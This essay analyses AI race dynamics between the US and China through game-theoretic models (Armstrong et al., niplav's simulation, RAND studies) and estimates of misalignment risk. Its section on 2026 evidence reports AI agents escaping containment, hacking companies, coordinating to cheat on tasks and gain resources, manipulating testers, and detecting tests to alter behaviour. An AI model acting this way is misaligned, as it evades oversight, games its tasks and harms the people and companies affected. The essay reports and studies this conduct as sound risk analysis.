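*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, models how far competitors would cut safety and is the source of the scale used here. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

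The number m measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If m is large, the most capable team will usually win whatever the others do, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. If m is small, a team that skimps can easily overtake a more capable one.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They are all in the same position, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning is worth s to the team, and another team's winning is worth s(1 − e), so turning a loss into a win gains it se. The expected gain from cutting safety is therefore

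ε × se/m.

The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI would now be more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is

ε × 1/n.

Each team keeps cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. Setting the two equal gives

s = m/(en), and a disaster risk of 1 − m/(en).

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams that compete to build AI first and can move faster by skimping on safety. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, the risk of catastrophe depends on n, on how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety (m), and on the teams' enmity (e). Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind which team wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's win as bad as a catastrophe. If m is greater than e times n, the teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero. With two teams and m = 1, the risk is 50% when e is 1, 33% when e is 0.75, and zero when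 e is 0.5. A team with no competitors would always choose complete safety, so in this model racing causes the entire risk.

The risk rises with the number of teams. With five teams and m = 1, it is 80% when e is 1 and 60% when e is 0.5. A race between the United States and China would probably involve several companies on each side, although American companies presumably fear one another's success less than they fear China's.

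Knowing who is ahead usually also raises the risk. Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the best team leads the second by d. The second team can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than d. If the leader chooses s, the second team can get at most s − d by undercutting it, compared with s(1 − e) by letting it win. The second team therefore does better by undercutting whenever s is above d/e, so the leader has to keep its safety down to that level, which is very low when the lead is small. Averaged over all possible leads between two teams, the risk is 67% when e is 1 and 42% when e is 0.5.

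In a third version, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. The table gives the risk in all three versions for two teams with m = 1.

| Enmity (e) | Value of rival victory (v) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

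In the middle version, the risk falls only to 33% as e approaches zero and the teams hardly care who wins. They still cut safety because each expects the others to. If a capable team took more care, it would lose to a less capable and more reckless one, which would be worse for everybody. So teams can keep racing because they fear that a rival is careless (a high r), even when they don't much mind the rival's values.

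In every version, though, the worse each side thinks the other's victory would be, the more likely a disaster becomes. In this model, v partly determines p, whereas the expected-value formula treats them as numbers that can be estimated separately. When there are two teams and nobody knows any team's capability, raising e, the teams' dread of each other's victory, from 0.5 to 1 halves each team's chance of building AI first and keeping control of it, from 50% to 25%.

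A government shouldn't talk itself into a rosier view of its rival, because if a Chinese victory would be terrible, believing otherwise won't improve it. But each side can make its own victory less bad for the other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. If China believed an American promise to share the benefits of AGI, Chinese developers would have less reason to cut corners. That would make America safer too, since a catastrophe caused by Chinese AI would also kill Americans.

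The result about information is harder to apply. It suggests that published rankings of American and Chinese models are dangerous, particularly when they show a close race. But inspectors checking an agreement would need to learn something about capabilities, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can interfere with building trust. Knowledge of rivals' progress is also separate from knowledge of how to make AI safe, so developers could share alignment research without revealing who is ahead.

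The percentages in the table aren't estimates of the actual risk. The model assumes that any team willing to go slowly enough can achieve complete safety, which nobody knows to be true. It also assumes that each increase in safety slows progress by the same amount, whereas some precautions, such as guarding a model against theft, may even protect a lead. It gives all the teams the same enmity and draws their capabilities from the same range, although America has perhaps ten times China's computing power. In the model, teams can't negotiate, and no customer or regulator punishes recklessness. The most important limitation is that the risk depends heavily on m, which nobody can observe. With two teams, no information and e = 1, the risk is 75% if m is 0.5 and zero if m is 2. The model gives good reason to expect racing to raise p, and to raise it more when v is low, but we can't use it to estimate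 the size of the increase.

### The evidence from 2026

Developers have recently lost control of AI systems in ways that were only hypothetical when Armstrong and colleagues wrote. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Nate Soares] and Sabien, 2026), a retrospective on the book of the same name, gives this chronology. AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. In July they started hacking other companies, which OpenAI disclosed at the end of the month. In August, an investigation by METR, a group that tests AI models, showed that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Groups of agents had coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

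Yudkowsky and his co-authors cite reports by METR and OpenAI as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone, so they have little reason to play this evidence down. But Rendall and colleagues, who consider the risk uncertain, cite the same reports for the same point.

A similar incident took place in July, during cybersecurity testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. This time the AI was Anthropic's, and according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, it manipulated people instead of hacking companies. Rendall and colleagues cite the institute's incident report to make the same point about broken rules.

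Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. They cite the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's report of its own tests on the model. A model may therefore pass a safety test because it is safe or because it recognized the test. This makes it harder for developers to move fast until a model fails a test, because the failure may never show up.

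Expert opinion is gloomy but imprecise. Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey predates the events of 2026, and an AI can seek power without succeeding. In November 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months and probably not in time.

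The incidents show that alignment can fail at two leading companies, both of which were competing hard. But none of this measures how much risk racing adds, because we have no comparison with similar companies that were under no pressure. With another six months, OpenAI might have found the flaw before its agents got out. Or it might have trained them the same way, because rewarding success makes agents useful, and found the flaw just as late.

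The expert statements have a similar gap. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% gives one value of p, but a government deciding whether to race needs two, one for racing and one for restraint. If the 30% assumes a race, the figure under restraint could be 5% or 29%.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about what extra time would achieve. If another year or two could greatly reduce the danger, as Amodei thinks, a race that uses up those years adds a lot to the risk of catastrophe. Lifland thinks safety needs many years, and he doesn't trust the companies' plans to shorten that by having AI do the research. On his view, racing might add a great deal of risk compared with a ten-year slowdown, but much less compared with a one-year slowdown. So someone more pessimistic about alignment may have less reason to want a short delay, unless it leads to a longer one, as Lifland hopes it would.

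### Can a state race first and be careful later?

Aschenbrenner (2024) would dispute that racing must raise the risk of misaligned catastrophe, since he expects a country far enough ahead to use part of its lead to work on safety. Bostrom's work on timing supports a version of this argument, although he is not considering a race between states.

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, AGI doesn't exist yet, so safety researchers have to work with weaker systems that may differ from it in important ways. In the second, developers have a system that is ready to become AGI but haven't fully deployed it, so researchers can study it directly and use its abilities in their work. He expects very rapid progress in safety for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of tractable problems. Under many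 assumptions about the risk, the best policy in his models is to move quickly through the first phase and pause briefly in the second.

The presence of a rival changes how much risk racing adds. If China were going to have AGI in 30 months whatever America did, an America that worked carefully and finished in 24 months would have 6 months to study the finished system before China caught up. If America raced and finished in 12 months, it would have 18. Safety researchers would have 30 months in total either way, but racing would let them spend more of those months with the finished system. If Bostrom is right that this is when they learn fastest, racing could make the American launch safer.

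Now suppose that the American push brings China's date forward to month 18, because China steals the American model or starts to race in earnest. America still has 6 months with the finished system, the same as at the careful pace, but its total time for safety research has shrunk from 30 months to 18. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on how much reaching AGI sooner lengthens America's lead over China, which may be why he is so worried about security at the companies.

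It also depends on whether the leader is willing to stop. After years of making speed its main aim, the country would have to pause just as it succeeded, and each month of pausing would use up some of the lead it had raced to gain. By then AI might be improving itself quickly, so that each month was worth more than the last. Aschenbrenner himself expects that period to be extremely tense. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

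Armstrong and colleagues' model supports both sides. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety is d/e, where d is its lead and e is the level of enmity, so a longer lead makes it more careful. But the same lead allows less safety when enmity is higher. A lead of 0.5 allows complete safety if e is 0.5, but only half as much if e is 1. A government that regards defeat as no better than extinction would be under the most pressure to keep going, and it is also the government most likely to have raced.

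Perhaps alignment depends little on effort, in which case neither racing nor restraint changes p much. Alignment could be so easy that even a hurried developer gets it right, or so hard that no developer does this century. Similarly, in Bostrom's simpler models, very fast and very slow progress in safety both favour launching sooner, the first because a short wait is enough and the second because waiting achieves little. The longest delays are worthwhile when progress is fairly slow but still fast enough to matter.

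Invented numbers show how this affects the average:

| How hard alignment is | Risk with restraint | Risk with racing |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 5% |
| Difficult | 20% | 50% |
| Nearly impossible | 95% | 95% |
| Average, if each is equally likely | 40% | 50% |

Racing adds 30 points in the middle case and nothing in the others, so it adds 10 points on average. Someone who was certain of the last row would have a much higher p and would think racing didn't affect it. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this view about present methods. They object to a race mainly because it stops people from deciding not to build superintelligence.

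One could also accept that more time would help but doubt that any realistic delay would provide much. Anthropic's recent decision is a useful test. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay applies to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, and lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

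The next day, Lifland published an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group based the estimate on its model of how quickly AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. The effect is small because only pretraining stops, and Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with the help of the models they already have. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

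Much AI progress also happens outside pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits on how good models may become at predicting text, and he listed advances outside pretraining among the plan's difficulties. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such limits would help, though less than other ways of slowing down.

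The two to three days measure how much later dangerous AI will arrive. Anthropic's aim was to make its next model safer and harder to steal, and it may get most of six weeks' benefit for that purpose while hardly slowing down. The delay also has little effect on the race. If America's lead is equally likely to be anything up to 12 months, a three-day delay raises the chance that China is first by less than one percentage point. However, the pause gives the whole field almost no extra time, and other American companies can carry on. Anthropic has said of a pause by a single company that "it would change who the front-runner is", in a remark quoted in a commentary on Amodei's September essay.

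Slowing the research itself would have a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The AI Futures Project estimates that the longer wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. Both delays are longer than a single wait because each generation of AI starts later and the delays add up. The total is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only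 slightly worse.

Gould and Bostock observe that this falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. So even if he is right about what that extra time would do, p may be only a little higher with racing than under the measures he has proposed so far. The difference would be larger if the alternative were a slowdown that lasted a year or two, but America's lead is too short for it to slow down that long and stay ahead.

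## What happens when both sides are given numbers?

Hardly anyone has combined estimates of the chance of catastrophe, the value of a rival victory and each side's chance of winning. The pseudonymous writer niplav did so in July 2024, in a forum post written as a dialogue between a supporter of pausing AI and a sceptic. niplav expected the estimates to favour not racing, but they slightly favoured racing, and in the dialogue the supporter of a pause changes his mind.

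niplav published every input along with the code, so anyone can change an assumption and see what happens. Most of the checks need only multiplication.

### niplav's simulation

niplav compares two policies. Either the United States races China to transformative AI, which plays the same role as AGI does here, or it drops out and China builds the technology alone. Extinction is worth 0. The value of 1 goes to AI built by an international consortium under no time pressure, and American victory scores a little less. The last column below multiplies each value by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

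| Who builds it | Average chance of catastrophe | Average value if the builder keeps control | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| China, alone | 15% | 0.85 | 0.722 |
| International project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.980 |

Racing leads to the outcome in either the first or second row, and it scored 0.754 on average. Not racing always leads to the outcome in the third row and scored 0.722. If a home victory is worth 1, niplav's v is about 0.84 when China wins a race and 0.89 when it builds AI alone.

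The risk figures are guesses. niplav used 10% for the United States, to represent what a typical reader might believe, and 20% for China, because the alignment problem gets less attention there. niplav didn't go higher than 20% partly because success might depend more on how hard alignment is than on how hard people try, and partly because Xi Jinping's government could act if he came to see AGI as a threat to human existence, whereas in America the issue would immediately become partisan. Without a race, niplav expected China to take about four more years and its risk to be five percentage points lower.

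niplav gives several reasons for valuing a Chinese victory as highly as 0.8. Extinction is probably so much worse than either country's victory that the two victories end up close together on the scale. Most of humanity's potential lies in settling the reachable universe after long reflection, and niplav expects nearly every government to handle that badly. American officials might also use the AI to seize power from the public, which niplav thinks has a 35% chance of happening. Over a long enough period, it may not matter much which country was ahead at the critical moment. niplav quotes someone who asks whether a visitor to Europe today would notice if Carthage had won the Punic Wars.

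The other reasons are about China as it is now. niplav considers Xi less callous than history's worst dictators and notes China's enormous reduction in poverty. Daily life there seems tolerable enough that niplav wouldn't give up a tenth of a lifespan to avoid it. niplav sets aside the persecution of the Uyghurs as a separate and difficult exercise. niplav also says the People's Republic has started no wars, which is wrong, since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

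The 35% chance of an American power grab fits the other numbers fairly well. If a democratic American victory were worth 1 and a power grab were as bad as a Chinese victory, an American victory would be worth 0.93 on average, close to niplav's 0.95. The argument from daily life is weaker because it is about a government that still needs its people's work.

niplav calls this a Monte Carlo analysis, which means that a computer draws each uncertain number at random many thousands of times and averages the results. The spread of the draws shows how much niplav doubts each figure. For a Chinese victory in a race, it is wide enough that about 5% of the draws are worse than extinction, compared with about 3% if China builds AI alone. But with independent draws, the average result depends only on the average inputs, which is why the multiplication in the table gives nearly the same answers as the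 simulation. The randomness adds nothing to the comparison of averages, except in one place, where it causes an error.

### An American lead that hardly counts

Racing scored 0.754, just over halfway from 0.640 (China wins the race) to 0.855 (the United States wins). This implies that the United States won about 53% of the simulated races, even though niplav assumed it was a year ahead.

The lead nearly vanished because of how the program chose the dates. Nobody knows when AGI will be feasible, so niplav used a wide range of dates, with a median of about 2037 for the United States. The program then drew an American date and a Chinese date separately. This meant AGI could be easy for China and extremely hard for America in the same run, even though both countries face the same technical problem. Differences of decades between the two dates swamped the one-year lead. niplav noticed the problem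 but thought it might affect the result only slightly.

Whether China's AGI date depends on America's matters a great deal. A commenter suggested drawing one American date and putting China a year behind it, give or take a year. The United States would then win about 84% of the races and racing would score 0.82, raising racing's advantage over not racing from 0.03 to 0.10. niplav later made China's date depend on America's and reported no perceptible change, which is hard to reconcile with an increase this large.

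A second simplification in niplav's model favours racing, because it makes China certain to be first if the United States doesn't race. Another commenter objected that China might slow down too, and niplav agreed that America might also go more slowly and still have a better than even chance of winning. Even if an unhurried America were no safer than a racing one and its victory were worth no more, a 24% chance of being first would be enough for not racing to match niplav's 0.754. With the corrected lead, America would need a 74% chance. A country that wins 84% of the time when it races might well still have that chance after a short delay.

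### Five points of safety

The comparison depends even more on how much racing adds to the risk. If America's risk in a race is about 16% instead of 10%, and all of niplav's other numbers stay the same, including the 53%, the two policies tie. Above that, not racing is better. With the corrected lead, they tie at about 22%. At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues give a racing side, racing would still be better in niplav's original version, but by less than 0.01.

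A change to China's risk can have the same effect. If China building alone carried an 11% risk instead of 15%, not racing would be as good as racing. The commenter who questioned the assumption that China would certainly win thought that an unpressured China would probably be safer than a racing America. In niplav's model, that means a risk below 10%, which is enough on its own to reverse the conclusion. The June 2026 forum post *China won’t win the AI race but would it be much worse* gives this view some support by arguing that the Communist Party may be more willing than Washington to stop a dangerous AI.

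Another commenter accused niplav of assuming the conclusion, since a race can't do much harm if effort hardly affects alignment. The commenter said people object to races because races reward developers who put in less effort. niplav replied that the model does include some effect (five points for China when it isn't racing, and eight points between a racing America and an international project) but conceded that the true effect could be larger.

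The overall level of danger isn't the most important factor in this model. In a footnote, niplav gives a personal estimate of about 55% for the risk, far above the model's 10%. Multiplying the odds of catastrophe by 11 in each case raises America's risk to 55%, and China's to 73% in a race and 66% alone. Both scores fall by more than half, but racing still scores higher, 0.33 to 0.29.

niplav's other personal estimates lead to a different answer. In a reply to a comment, niplav put the overall risk at about 60%, mostly from scenarios with a race, and the risk without a race at about 45%. If racing carries a 60% risk whoever wins, it scores 0.35 and not racing scores 0.47. Not racing would win even if the United States were certain to win the race. So niplav's own beliefs, as opposed to those niplav attributed to a typical reader, seem to support the side of the argument that lost in the dialogue.

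| Change to niplav's inputs | Racing | Not racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.754 | 0.722 |
| America wins 84% of races instead of 53% | 0.821 | 0.722 |
| America's risk in a race is 20% | 0.704 | 0.722 |
| China's risk when building alone is 10% | 0.754 | 0.765 |
| Chinese victories are worth half as much | 0.605 | 0.361 |
| The odds of every catastrophe are 11 times higher | 0.327 | 0.289 |
| The risk is 60% with a race and 45% without | 0.352 | 0.468 |

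The row with the halved values shows that risk isn't the only thing that matters. If a Chinese victory is worth about 0.4, America's risk in a race has to reach 58% before not racing is better, compared with 16% in the original. The value of a Chinese victory has such a large effect because, in niplav's model, America is certain to lose unless it races.

niplav's inputs aren't the only reasonable ones, and someone else got the opposite result. The commenter who thought an unpressured China would be safer had built a similar model a few weeks earlier. In that model racing was bad, and the commenter "had to really contort the parameter values" to change the answer. But it was a rough draft, and the commenter admitted that its assumptions might be unfair. Two years later, a commenter on the post about China wrote that the case for racing could succeed with careful choices of parameters, if coordination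 was impossible, but called the argument sloppy. That commenter was more troubled that people who make the argument so rarely treat racing as a matter for regret.

### When is an international project worth seeking?

niplav then considered a third policy. Instead of racing, the United States could try to persuade China and others to join the international project, for example by demonstrating in the laboratory how alignment can fail. If it fails to persuade them, China builds AI alone.

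With a 10% chance of success this policy scored 0.748, just below racing, and with a 20% chance it scored 0.774. niplav therefore reported that seeking the project is better if it has at least a 20% chance of succeeding. But niplav tried only those two figures, and the actual threshold is lower. Call the chance of success s. Seeking the project is worth

0.722 + s(0.980 − 0.722),

which exceeds 0.754 once s passes 12–13%. The difference matters to the story. At the end of the dialogue, the sceptic says that 10% doesn't sound crazy but that 20% is too high to believe, so the threshold falls in the range he might accept.

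Correcting the American lead has the opposite effect. If racing scores 0.82, the project needs a 38% chance of success, because the United States gives up much more by not racing.

That higher threshold assumes that a failed attempt leaves America out of the race permanently. Few supporters of an international project propose this. One of them told niplav that a country can seek an agreement and still race while a major country refuses to join, and that a rival has no reason to negotiate with a country that would never compete. If a failed attempt didn't set the United States back at all, any chance of success would be worth pursuing. If it instead shortened the one-year lead by six months, America's chance of winning would fall from 84% to 69%, and the attempt would be worthwhile if it had at least a 17% chance of succeeding. What the United States does after a failure therefore matters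 about as much as how likely failure is.

niplav's figures for the project itself may be too favourable. A 2% risk of catastrophe is very low. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under the most favourable of several plans, which involves strong international cooperation. Using 7% in niplav's original model raises the threshold only from about 12% to 15%.

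Delay could matter more. niplav expected the project to take about 20 years longer than an American race but didn't count the value lost by waiting. If waiting reduced the project's value by a tenth, perhaps because many people would die before they could benefit from the technology, the threshold would rise to 20%. The delay could also be shorter, as in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

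Whether an agreement has a 5% or a 40% chance depends mostly on politics, and partly on engineering. The plan that Rodriguez and Cox describe would let each country regulate its own companies while the others checked what they were doing. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The first checking equipment would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If those estimates are right, a government can't easily cite the cost of inspections as its reason for refusing an agreement. The estimates are much less useful for judging whether Washington and Beijing would want one.

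### Other estimates on the same scale

The commenter who found niplav's biggest omission pointed out that if both countries would rather go slowly, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. niplav agreed and regretted not knowing how to put this into numbers.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models this problem as a choice by two identical countries between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

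A country whose rival is holding back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average by accelerating, because it becomes more likely to get the larger prize. It loses c. If

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a trust dilemma, and mutual restraint can hold.

Abraham and colleagues give no numbers, but we can add some on the scale used here. Let A be 1 and B be v, and suppose that a country that holds back while its rival accelerates still has a 30% chance of being first. If v is 0.8, accelerating is better whatever the rival does only if the added danger lowers the expected value by less than 0.04, which is the loss from a little over four extra percentage points of catastrophe risk. If v is 0.5, the limit is 0.10. With niplav's v of about 0.84, the limit is roughly 0.03, so if racing added five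 points of risk, restraint would be stable as long as each country trusted the other to hold back.

The model may overstate the need for trust because it assumes that both countries suffer the full c if either accelerates, even when the careful country wins. A country that expects its rival to accelerate therefore can't reduce the danger by being careful, so accelerating is always its best reply. Suppose instead that the danger arises only when an accelerating country builds AGI first. With v at 0.8 and x at 30%, a country would then do better to hold back even against a rival that was certain to accelerate, as long as c was above about 0.13. The original assumption suits a danger such as a war started by the race, but it suits misalignment less well because the careful country's own AI should be safer.

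In a second version, the countries choose their pace each round, and any round may produce AGI. Until it arrives, they earn ordinary returns from AI. If steady development pays better in the meantime than rushing, those returns can sustain an agreement, but only while AGI seems distant. Suppose that accelerating would bring a net gain of 0.05 if AGI arrived in the current round. With a 10% chance of arrival per round, restraint is stable if it earns 0.006 more per round than breaking away would. With a 50% chance, it must earn 0.05 more. An agreement that once looked safe could therefore break down as AGI gets close, unless the governments have also come to fear c more.

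In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) reaches a gloomier result from another prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Sabotage is missing from niplav's model, in which the only ways to lose are to come second or to lose control. But economic growth is a poor measure of the stakes if one outcome is extinction.

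Greenblatt doesn't address who would win a race, but his figures help estimate the input that most affects niplav's result. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under strong international cooperation and 75% when almost nobody makes a dedicated effort at safety. If a race moved developers a tenth of the way along that range, it would add about seven percentage points of risk. In niplav's original model, an increase of six points is enough to make racing the worse choice.

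A participant in a forum discussion in October 2025 offered one more number, on why a Chinese win would be bad. About two fifths of the harm, the participant suggested, comes from a higher risk of misaligned AI takeover and three fifths from a worse future if no takeover happens. The harm of a rival's coming first splits neatly into those two parts:

(r − p) + (1 − r)(1 − v).

The first part of the harm is the extra risk, and the second is the value lost when the rival keeps control. A ratio of two to three isn't enough to determine v, which also depends on p and r. If p is 10% and r is 20%, as in niplav's model, v is about 0.81. If r is 30%, v falls to 0.57. niplav's inputs split the harm 44% to 56%, close to the participant's estimate. The agreement is weak support for either, since both are guesses by people in the same online community. The participant also warned that China is most likely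 to win when the race is close, and a close race is probably more dangerous whoever wins it.

The table below also includes Katzke and Futerman's example of a state that cares only about its survival. That state's v is 0, far from niplav's.

| Estimate | Risk of catastrophe | Value of rival victory (v) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| niplav's model | 10% (US racing), 20% (China racing), 15% (China alone) | 0.84 in a race, 0.89 alone | Racing 0.754, not racing 0.722 |
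| niplav's model with a one-year lead that counts | As above | As above | Racing 0.82, not racing 0.72 |
| niplav's personal risk estimates | About 60% with a race, 45% without | As above | Racing 0.35, not racing 0.47 |
| Katzke and Futerman's example | 10% if the US builds it | 0 | Building 0.9, not building 0.8 |
| Greenblatt | 7% to 75%, depending on effort and cooperation | None given | No comparison of winners |
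| Forum participant, October 2025 | Two fifths of the harm of a Chinese win | 0.81, if p is 10% and r is 20% | No comparison of policies |
| Abraham and colleagues | A shared cost c, with no number | B relative to A, with no numbers | Accelerate if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c |

The American lead is the best-evidenced of these inputs. People can compare models and count chips, although they still disagree about how many months ahead the US is. The lead is also the input that niplav's program handled worst, and correcting the error helps the case for racing.

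Expert surveys and the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about the level of risk, but neither is precise enough to distinguish 10% from 30%. Estimates of how much racing increases that risk rest almost entirely on judgement. So do estimates of v, even though facts about Chinese government and daily life inform them, because nobody has seen how any government behaves once it holds a decisive strategic advantage. Estimating the chance of an international agreement is mostly political forecasting, informed by a few engineering facts.

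One commenter thought that so many arbitrary choices showed the futility of using numbers, and that niplav might as well have ranked the outcomes from best to worst. niplav correctly answered that a ranking isn't enough, because the decision also depends on how likely each outcome is. The numbers also help explain why niplav and the commenter with the rival model disagreed about whether to race. The published inputs show that it would be enough for them to disagree about whether China, left to build AGI alone, would run a 15% risk of catastrophe or one below 10%.

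## Do these comparisons understate the risk of misalignment?

In niplav's model, raising America's risk of catastrophe from 10% to 16% was enough to reverse the result. Anyone's estimate of that risk could be off by six percentage points, which wouldn't matter much if the errors were equally likely to favour either side. But critics of racing argue that the errors mostly favour racing, because people who compare the two dangers underestimate the risk of misalignment or give too little weight to what it would destroy. There is also a respectable case for the opposite bias.

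### If AI can defeat a superpower

People who fear a Chinese victory usually assume that AI could overwhelm the armed forces of a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman argue that someone who expects AI to be this powerful should expect a higher risk of losing control of it than someone who doesn't. They take no position on how likely loss of control is in general.

Part of their argument is that a system that can defeat the Chinese army can also defeat the American one, so its makers would be helpless if they lost control of it. That is true, but a comparison that scores loss of control at 0 already accounts for how severe it would be.

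The part about likelihood matters more. To make its owner dominant, the system would have to beat today's armies, every other advanced AI of its time, and any coalition of the two. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage suggests that AI is improving extremely fast, perhaps because it is building its own successors. At that speed, the methods that controlled one system may fail on the next, far more capable one, and researchers would have very little time to invent new methods. Bauschard makes the same point against Amodei, asking why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances.

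Taking v from one future and the risk from another is a mistake. In the table below, racing cuts q from 30% to 10%, and the risk is the same whichever side builds AGI. The other numbers are invented.

| | v | Risk with restraint | Risk with racing | Restraint scores | Racing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaps ahead suddenly | 0.3 | 20% | 40% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| AI improves gradually | 0.9 | 5% | 10% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
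| v from the sudden leap, risks from gradual progress | 0.3 | 5% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Restraint is better in both possible futures, and racing is better only if we mix assumptions from the two. Trump's public position resembles this mixture, since he believes both that whoever wins AI wins and that a strong president is enough of a guardrail.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing, but their suggestion that a decisive advantage may not require a leap in capability weakens this argument. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, where anyone with level 30 AI would dominate those with level 15, although no single step in between gives that power. A country with a long enough lead could then advance steadily, checking each system before building the next, and still become dominant.

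Katzke and Futerman answer in a footnote that if one country were slowly pulling ahead, the others would see defeat coming and could spy on its project or attack it. They add that gradual advances tend to spread across borders, so the gap might never become wide enough for dominance. This seems right, and it means that the gradual route to dominance, though safer, is also less likely.

Recent evidence makes the fast route more plausible than it was when they wrote. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now think that some time in 2027, AI systems working alone will probably become more useful to an AI company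 than the best human researchers working without AI.

However, a sudden leap would be as dangerous for a Chinese developer as for an American one. If the risk in the table's first row were 40% under either policy, racing would score 0.56 and restraint only 0.47. The consistency argument therefore also depends on the claim that haste does more harm when AI is improving quickly. That is plausible, because losing a few months of safety work matters most when only a few months are available. Without that claim, the argument shows that supporters of racing should expect more danger, but not that they should stop racing.

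### Ten points at different starting levels

A 10-percentage-point rise in risk cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a ninth if the risk starts at 10% (from 90% to 80%), but by half if it starts at 80% (from 20% to 10%).

The extra ten points of risk do about the same harm in both cases, because either way one more future in ten ends in disaster. But racing has less benefit when the starting risk is 80%, because beating China is worth something only if the winner controls its AI, which is unlikely at that level of risk.

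If the risk is the same whichever side builds AGI, the expected value of a policy becomes

(1 − p)(1 − q + qv).

With v at 0.5, cutting q from 30% to 10% raises the second factor from 0.85 to 0.95. Racing is then worthwhile only if it preserves at least 0.85/0.95, or about 89%, of the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The extra risk this allows, in percentage points, depends on the starting level of risk.

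| Risk with restraint | Most that racing may add if v = 0.5 | Most that racing may add if v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 30% | 7.4 points | 2.9 points |
| 50% | 5.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 80% | 2.1 points | 0.8 points |

Someone who uses a cautious figure such as 10% for the sake of argument, but believes the true figure is 50%, allows racing to add nearly twice as much risk as their own beliefs justify.

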